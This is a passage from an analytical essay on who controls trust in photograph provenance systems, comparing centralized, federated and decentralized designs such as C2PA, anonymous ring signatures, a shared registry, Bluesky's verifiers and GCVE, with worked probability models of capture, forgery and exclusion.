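2. For herself, she chooses *r* = 6 and gets *t* = 18.
3. She hashes the photograph together with both values of *t*. Suppose this gives a total challenge of 9. She could not have predicted it.
4. The two challenges must add up to 9. Ben's is already 4, so hers must be 5. She needs her secret to answer it: 6 + 5 × 3 = 21, which she shortens to 10 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
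5. A reader checks that the challenges add up to 9 and that both answers fit. For Ben, 2⁵ and 12 × 13⁴ both give 9. For Amina, 2¹⁰ and 18 × 8⁵ both give 12.

The reader now knows that Amina or Ben signed this photograph, but not which one. Someone who knew neither secret could have made up one part in advance, but not both. Real systems use much larger numbers, so nobody can work out a secret from the published value.

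Paquin's two methods use more complex proofs and do not require the agency to publish a list of its members. In the first, the agency gives each photographer a signed set of facts about her, called a BBS credential, and she proves that hers includes the fact "agency photographer". In the second, the photographer signs the picture with an ordinary certificate, and a program then replaces the identifying parts of the record with a proof that the certificate was valid and came from a trusted authority. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but current checking programs would need changes to read either kind of proof.

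In the IPTC's July 2026 answers to common questions, the consultant Paul Reinitz argues that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. He recommends that a photographer identify herself to a news organisation, which then signs for her. That works today, but she has to trust the newsroom to protect her name. Paquin's methods would remove that risk once she has her credential. Reinitz is still right that somebody has to check her first, and whoever does so can refuse her.

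As with the Pixel's single-use keys, anonymity would make it harder to stop a forger, because the agency could not tell whose credential to revoke. Anonymity is also weak in a small group, where an official who knows that Ben was abroad can work out that Amina took the picture.

### A registry with limits on ownership

*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes a way to protect photographers by dividing information among organisations. A camera sends a server the photograph's hash and the camera's identity, which is encrypted so that only the manufacturer can read it. The server forwards only the encrypted identity to the manufacturer, which confirms that the camera is genuine. The server then records the hash on a blockchain that several organisations run together. As a result, neither the server nor the manufacturer alone can tell which camera took which picture.

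Ryan wants press-freedom and fact-checking groups to run the blockchain, and would exclude news producers such as Reuters because of their editorial interests. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (Ryan, June 2026) adds rules against concentration. No organisation could own more than a set share of the validators (the computers that approve new records), and related organisations would count as one. The main text gives no number for the cap. Operators would register publicly so outsiders could look for shared owners, board members or legal jurisdictions.

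The consortium would have to remove any validator that obeyed a government order to break its rules. New records need approval from about two thirds of the validators, so a network of ten could tolerate three bad ones, but four could block a photographer's records. Spreading validators across countries would therefore force a censor to pressure several organisations under different laws.

The network is still a design, though Ryan has built a prototype with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. He considers forming the coalition the main remaining challenge. A foundation would run the first version by itself. The removal rule could also, over time, leave the consortium consisting mostly of organisations in a few liberal democracies, because groups in repressive countries would be the most likely to receive orders they could not refuse.

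Camera makers would still hold an important power, because a manufacturer could decline to confirm a camera and Ryan places manufacturers outside the consortium's control. An optional feature for tracing and revoking compromised cameras adds a "Governing Server", and Ryan acknowledges that the server's integrity is the most critical assumption in that part of the system.

Ryan expects records to survive compression and cropping, but the February version uses an exact hash of the pixels, which changes when a social media platform compresses a picture. Platforms could register the new versions themselves, as Ryan suggests, but readers would then depend on the platforms again.

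### Bluesky's trusted verifiers

Bluesky, a social network with more than 40 million users by late 2025, lets several organisations issue marks of authenticity. It first let people use a web address they controlled as their username, so an account called nytimes.com must have the newspaper's cooperation. By April 2025 more than 270,000 accounts had done this. They did not need Bluesky's approval, but they relied on a domain registrar to keep serving them.

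That month Bluesky added blue check marks. It issues some itself and lets "trusted verifiers" issue others, beginning with the *New York Times*, *Wired* and *The Athletic*. A newspaper can vouch for its reporters by publishing a record with each reporter's account, username and display name. If a reporter changes either name, the record no longer applies. Readers can tap the mark to see who issued it.

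Anyone can publish a verification record, but Bluesky's app shows a check mark only if Bluesky has approved the verifier. Other apps on the same open network can choose which verifiers to recognize, and one, Deer.social, has let users pick their own. Since most people use the official app, its default list matters far more than the lists other apps use.

Bluesky's first choice of verifiers also shows why Ryan wants to count related organisations as one. Two of the first three, *The New York Times* and *The Athletic*, belong to the New York Times Company. A reporter whom no verifier will approve can still post, use her own web address and apply to Bluesky directly, so a refusal is less serious than one from C2PA.

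### GCVE and the register of software flaws

Many people in computer security depend on the CVE programme, a central register that gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that companies and researchers know they are discussing the same one. The US government pays for it, and in April 2025 its funding nearly lapsed before officials extended the contract. On 16 April, the day the contract was due to end, a Luxembourg group announced an alternative called GCVE.

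*GCVE* (Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a system in which each participating organisation receives its own number and can then label security flaws without asking anyone. For example, GCVE-1-2026-0001 would be a record from organisation 1. Organisations publish records on their own servers, and a signed directory lists where to find them. Users download the directory, check its signature and choose which publishers to trust.

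GCVE lets publishers set their own policies on how and when to disclose security flaws, but they must explain their methods, and users judge the results. A company can publish a correction to another publisher's record without that publisher's agreement. As a result, users may have to sort through duplicate, contradictory or malicious records. People scrolling through news photographs will not do that work, though a security team can employ someone to do it.

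The GCVE project sensibly reserved the number 0 for existing CVE records, so people could try GCVE without giving up the system they already used. A new provenance list could do the same by accepting C2PA's approved signers and adding others.

GCVE has its own point of concentration in CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, which operates the initiative and maintains the main software for using it. CIRCL's software also powers GCVE's public database, which opened in January 2026 and combines more than 25 sources. Dulaunoy, who belongs to both GCVE and CIRCL, argues that the directory is small and easy to copy, so others could take over if an operator failed.

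That makes recovery easier than it would be with a central database. But if CIRCL removed a publisher from the directory, most users would probably stop receiving its records, even though its server was still running. To keep receiving them, users would have to notice the removal and either add the publisher themselves or switch to someone else's copy of the directory.

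## The three designs compared on capture, censorship and resilience

A captured authority can sign something false or refuse to sign something genuine, and a rule that guards against one usually makes the other easier. Provenance systems also have to withstand theft and breakdowns. The three designs handle these problems differently.

### Four events

This section compares what happens under each design when a government orders an authority to exclude a signer or sign something false, when a thief gains control of a signing key, and when the organisation running the system fails. Provenance systems for photographs are too new to have faced most of these events, so many of the cases below come from printing, websites and software. The browser makers' lists stand in for a federated design. Four companies each keep a list and follow some common rules, although they don't formally recognise one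 another's decisions.

| Event | Centralized design | Federated design | Decentralized design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government orders the exclusion of a signer | The order works almost everywhere. From 1637, a London printer missing from the Star Chamber's list had no lawful press to run. | The order works if all the issuers obey the same law. Several issuers dropped sanctioned Russian companies, which then turned to a state authority. | Nobody can carry out the order for everyone. Volunteers designed the PGP servers so that no government could make them delete a key. |
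| A government orders a false signature | One office can authenticate a lie. French officials let the *Encyclopédie* appear under a false Neuchâtel imprint. | List keepers can refuse to cooperate. Browser makers blocked Kazakhstan's interception certificates. | The government has to win over people the reader trusts. By default, GnuPG needs one fully trusted signer or three partly trusted ones. |
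| A thief gains control of a key | One body can revoke it, if checking programs look. Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates, but an approved checker still accepted a forgery. | Each list keeper has to act. Most had dropped DigiNotar within a week of the first public warning. | Nobody can clean up for everyone. After vandals spoiled two PGP keys in 2019, GnuPG's developers had to change the program. |
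| The operator fails | Everyone loses the service together. The register of software flaws nearly lost its funding in April 2025. | Customers can move. Entrust's bought certificates from other issuers. | Old records can outlive the operator. OpenTimestamps proofs would still work if the service closed. |

Decentralized systems resist governments because nobody can withdraw a key for everyone. That also means nobody can stop a thief for everyone.

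A central body should protect better against thieves, but C2PA's rules weaken this advantage. C2PA recommends that signers attach proof that their certificate had not been revoked when they signed. This helps an honest photographer whose certificate later expires, but a thief can attach the same proof until somebody discovers the theft. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that anyone can replace the time-stamp on a signed picture without detection. An investigator therefore can't rely on the displayed date to tell the thief's pictures from the owner's.

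### The order of June 2026

The US government showed how quickly a state can make a private company withdraw a product. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, about seven hours later.

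Officials worried that a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could expose powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said the letter gave no specific details. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated online access to a model as an export, although its published opinions, the first from 2009, had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but Anthropic had obeyed long before any court could rule.

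The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to cooperate with the government on security protocols, including for future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

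A certificate authority that received a similar letter would face the same pressure to comply before contesting it, although this order concerned dangerous software rather than speech, and export law might not apply to a trust list. The authority might also have to do more than the government asked. If it had protected photographers' privacy by not recording their nationality, it could not cut off only the foreign ones and might have to withdraw the app for everyone. Eighteen days without credentials could cover the end of an election campaign.

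### Five authorities and one picture

One defence is for a checking program to accept a picture only if at least *k* of *n* authorities have approved it. Suppose an attacker captures each authority with probability *p*, independently of the others.

To forge a picture, the attacker needs *k* captured authorities. To exclude a genuine picture, he has to leave fewer than *k* honest ones, so he needs *n* − *k* + 1. The chance of capturing at least *m* authorities is

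P(*m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from *i* = *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* authorities from *n*.

If there are five authorities, each with a 5 percent chance of being captured, and three must agree, then forgery and exclusion both require capturing at least three. There are ten ways to choose three authorities, so the chance of capturing exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113 percent. Capturing four or five adds about 0.003 percent, so forgery and exclusion each have a chance of about 0.12 percent.

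The last two columns add a 2 percent chance that a single law or owner captures every authority at once.

| Rule | Forgery | Exclusion | Forgery with shared capture | Exclusion with shared capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 5% | 5% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 0.00003% | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 2.0% | 24.2% |

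These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often outsiders capture provenance authorities. The comparison between the rules is more useful than any single percentage. If any one of the five authorities is enough, exclusion is almost impossible, but forgery is easier than with a single authority. Requiring all five has the opposite effect.

Website certificates follow the any-one rule for forgery, because every authority on a browser's list can issue a certificate for any site. With fifty authorities and the same 5 percent chance of capture for each, an attacker has a 92 percent chance of holding at least one. A commercial site also needs all four browser makers to accept its certificate, and an attacker has an 18.5 percent chance of holding at least one of them. Both forgery and exclusion are therefore fairly easy on the web in principle. The web has done better in practice,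 partly because the real chance of capture is probably far below 5 percent and partly because public logs help people catch false certificates.

C2PA also lets any one listed authority certify a product. Because its list is short, a forger has fewer authorities to try, but a developer refused by one authority also has fewer alternatives. A three-of-five rule would reduce both risks, but the small company in Nairobi would need to satisfy three authorities, and perhaps pay all three, before anyone accepted its pictures.

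### When authorities fall together

The possibility of shared capture raises the risk under the three-of-five rule from 0.12 percent to 2.1 percent. That is still less than a third of the risk with a single authority, but almost all of the 2.1 percent comes from the shared event.

Adding authorities barely reduces the risk, which is still 2.0 percent with nine authorities and a rule that five must agree. Making the original five more independent would help much more. If their chance of shared capture were halved to 1 percent, the risk would fall to 1.1 percent.

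The same law can capture several authorities, as the sanctions on Russian companies showed, and so can a common owner. Authorities in five countries could also share signing software, a cloud provider or a vulnerable algorithm. Ryan's proposed cap on validators deals with common owners by counting related organisations as one, but an attacker could still exploit a flaw in software that all the validators run.

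According to C2PA, its steering committee had 11 members in September 2025. If all of them vote and the early charter's three-quarters rule still applies, a proposal needs nine votes and three members can block it. If an attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of capturing each member, the chance of controlling at least three is 1.5 percent, and the chance of controlling at least nine is about one in ten billion. Paralysing the committee would therefore be far easier than taking it over. Paralysis could also be serious, because the committee might be unable to vote a rogue authority off the list. But several members are large American technology companies, so their shared exposure to US law is probably a greater danger than the capture of members one by one.

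Orban (2026), in *Civilizational Metamaterials*, argues that someone who can defeat an institution's provenance system can probably defeat its other checks as well. But Orban's formula treats this correlation as reducing the share of errors that get through, when it should increase it. If two independent checks each catch 90 percent of errors, 1 percent get past both. If the same attackers tend to beat both checks, more than 1 percent should get through, possibly as many as 10 percent. Orban's formula gives only 0.19 percent at maximum correlation.

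### Perfect signatures from a corrupt institution

Orban also argues that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is more dangerous than a sound institution with weak ones, because valid signatures give people false assurance. He does not test this, but it is plausible. A record with a valid signature can still contain false statements, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. In Trattner and colleagues' experiment, people trusted news outlets more when they saw detailed records they could not check.

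An interior ministry could film its own officers posing as violent protesters and sign the video with well-protected keys, and every check would succeed. An honest local newspaper might keep its key on an old laptop, where a thief could copy it and use it to publish a fake photograph in the newspaper's name. The newspaper could disown the picture, explain what happened and get a new key. The ministry would not want to correct its video, and its strong security would prevent anyone else from casting doubt on the signature.

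Even when the ministry uses strong signatures to lie, they have the advantage of linking it to the lie. Orban describes SCITT, an internet standard under which a public log issues receipts for signed statements. An institution cannot later deny making a statement while other people hold the receipt. If the government changed, prosecutors could use the signed video as evidence against the officials who made it.

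Weak signatures can also do more damage than the newspaper example suggests, because any forger may be able to exploit a weak system, while only the ministry can use its own keys. If forgeries became common enough, readers would stop believing the honest newspaper too.

Orban's claim is most convincing when people have no second source. A ministry's signed video from a closed border zone is more dangerous than one from a city square full of witnesses with phones. His argument also shows a limit of C2PA's assurance levels, which grade how well a product protects its keys but not the signer's honesty. C2PA could hardly grade honesty without becoming the judge of truth it says it does not want to be.

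### Fragmentation, choice and speed

One drawback of federated designs is fragmentation. If several bodies keep their own lists, a picture may pass in one app and fail in another, and a photographer may have to satisfy all the bodies. The split between Apple's system and C2PA's already creates this problem for picture desks.

A single list does not guarantee agreement either. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that conforming programs with the same trust lists and version of the standard should always agree about a record. They found that C2PA's did not, and blamed loose rules, missing information such as version numbers, and a certification process that does not examine source code. Better testing could remove those contradictions. But when two list keepers disagree about whether a signer is trustworthy, the disagreement is useful to readers, and an app could show both verdicts.

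The objection that readers cannot judge many lists is harder to answer. Most will never open the settings. Even people with money at stake often leave decisions to others, as *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes in its review of decentralized autonomous organisations. These are online groups whose members govern by voting, usually with one vote for each digital token they own. Few members vote and a few people hold many of the tokens, so control can become centralized in practice.

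Readers may do better with familiar names than with lists. The draft *Web Domain Trust Anchor proposal* would let the owner of a web address sign pictures independently, and the checking program would show the address. A reader in Nairobi may know nothing about certificate authorities but have a sound opinion of her local newspaper's website. This would work well for established publishers but do little for an unknown witness, and a forger could register a misspelled version of a familiar address.

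The objection about speed is largely correct. Balietti and colleagues note that quick decisions from the top often work better in a crisis than scattered efforts, and a stolen key is a crisis. But fast revocation can also be used to censor quickly.

A federation could let any one of five authorities suspend a signer for three days but require three of them to agree to a permanent removal. In the model without shared capture, an attacker would have a 22.6 percent chance of being able to misuse the suspension power but only a 0.12 percent chance of being able to make a removal permanent. Three days could still be long enough to keep a story from spreading, so the rules would need to stop authorities from renewing a suspension or taking turns to impose one.

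### Separating the five powers

Somebody has to admit signers, decide what records contain, revoke certificates and display the results. Somebody may also be able to see who checks which picture. If different bodies hold these powers, an attacker who captures one cannot control everything.

Different bodies govern and administer C2PA's conformance programme, but Google is represented in both and has its own products in the programme.

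Separation also creates more places where someone can block a picture. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of capturing a single body that controls admission, revocation and display. If three bodies each hold one of these powers, and the attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of capturing each, the chance of capturing at least one is 14.3 percent. Separation therefore reduces the damage a single captured body can do but can make exclusion more likely.

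Alternatives at each stage reduce this drawback. The IPTC decides which publishers are on its list, while the authority that issued a certificate can revoke it under its own policies. Checking programs should not trust a revoked certificate just because it is still on the list. If one authority revokes a publisher's certificate unfairly, the publisher can apply to four others. If each body has a 5 percent chance of failing, a forger who needs the IPTC and at least one of the five authorities has a 1.1 percent chance of success. A publisher's chance of being excluded is still about 5 percent, because the IPTC has no substitute.

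### Public logs

Public logs mainly reduce the risk of false signatures. They exposed Symantec's faulty certificates, and they could help a news agency discover that an authority had issued a certificate in its name.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) offers some theoretical support with a mathematical model of a seller who can lie about quality. When the record exposes lies more often, the seller lies less, but he also settles for a lower level of trust because a good reputation is harder to maintain. If the same is true of certificate authorities, logs could make them behave better but look worse, and readers might wrongly conclude that an older system without logs was safer.

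C2PA publishes its trust list on GitHub, where outsiders can compare versions and see which authorities C2PA has added or removed. It could also publish how many applicants it refuses and why, without naming those who want privacy. This would expose some censorship that certificate logs miss.

The main drawback of a log is the risk to photographers. C2PA (2024) advises against storing provenance records on blockchains for privacy reasons, although it accepts that a blockchain could help protect a separate database from tampering. A log of the authorities' decisions would be much safer than a log of individual cameras or pictures.

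### Reasons and appeals

A duty to give reasons makes unfair removals harder to disguise. When the French website certificate authority Certigna found a fault in the identifiers inside its certificates, it filed a public report, Mozilla's *Certigna*, in which it had to state whether it had stopped issuing certificates and why. By contrast, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June 2026 without seeing the government's letter.

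Appeals also need an independent reviewer. C2PA acknowledged in 2025 that it had not requested an independent review of its specifications, though others had conducted some. In its harms assessment, C2PA suggests that future guidance for when a platform's software misreads a credential should follow the Santa Clara Principles, which are standards for openness and appeals in content moderation.

A forger could keep signing while an appeal is pending. Suspending the signer first would protect readers, but an honest photographer would then lose her credential before anyone heard her case. Giving detailed reasons for a removal could also teach forgers how to avoid detection, which is why Apple keeps its fraud model secret. An outside judge who could see the confidential evidence would reduce that problem. Secret government orders are harder to address, because the list keeper may be barred from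 telling even the person it removes the real reason.

### Lists that readers choose

If readers add their own lists, as C2PA allows, a refused photographer can still reach people who trust somebody else to vouch for her. Few readers will change their settings, so this gives most photographers little protection.

Extra lists are more useful to newsrooms, courts and human-rights groups, which can pay someone to choose lists carefully. Their software could recognise a photographer C2PA had rejected, and their published reports could reach a much wider audience.

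People can also choose bad lists. A political movement could set up its own authority and approve its own fabrications, and its supporters would see them as verified. A checking program can reduce this risk by naming the list behind each result, so that users can tell "trusted by this party's list" from "trusted by C2PA".

### Anonymous signing

Anonymous signing reduces surveillance and makes it harder to punish an individual photographer. An authority can't obey a government order to revoke her credential if nobody can tell which one is hers. But the government can still order the authority to remove the app she uses, which would also hurt everyone else who relies on it.

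Like the Pixel's single-use keys, anonymous credentials also protect forgers. An issuer could contain the damage from a theft by limiting how many pictures each credential can sign in a day, but a news photographer covering a riot might reach the limit while she still needs to sign more.

Apple's single signature for all reference images hides the photographer from the public, but leaves Apple in control of every image.

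### No penalty for unmarked content

The other safeguards make capture or abuse less likely. Under a rule against penalising unmarked content, platforms would not remove or demote a picture merely because it lacked a credential, and the law would not require one for publication. An attacker would therefore gain less by excluding someone from the credential system.

This matters because readers should trust unmarked pictures less as more genuine pictures carry visible credentials. The earlier calculation assumed that 80 percent of pictures were genuine, so that is how likely a reader should think any picture is to be genuine when none carry credentials. If 10 percent of genuine pictures carry them, the likelihood for an unmarked picture is about 2 percentage points lower. At 90 percent coverage, it is about 51 points lower.

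Multiplying these drops by the exclusion risks in the model, including shared capture, gives the average harm from exclusion, compared with a world without credentials:

- With a single authority and 90 percent coverage, it is 6.9 percent of 51 points, or about 3.5 points.
- With three of five authorities and the same coverage, it is about 1.1 points.
- With a single authority and 10 percent coverage, it is only about 0.1 points.

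By this measure, a single authority whose credentials few people depend on can do less harm than a well-designed federation whose credentials almost everyone depends on. An excluded photographer would still be at a disadvantage, because in this model readers could completely believe pictures from rivals with valid credentials.

A rule against penalizing media without credentials can control what platforms and governments do, but it can't stop readers from assuming that such media is false. C2PA's harms assessment warns of this "implied falsehood" and proposes warning large social media companies about the risks of making credentials compulsory.

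The rule would also help some forgers, since they could post unmarked fakes without losing reach. Platforms would still need other ways to find those fakes, such as fact-checking and examining the accounts that post them. That work costs more than checking for a credential, so platforms have a financial reason to penalise unmarked pictures even if no government asks them to.
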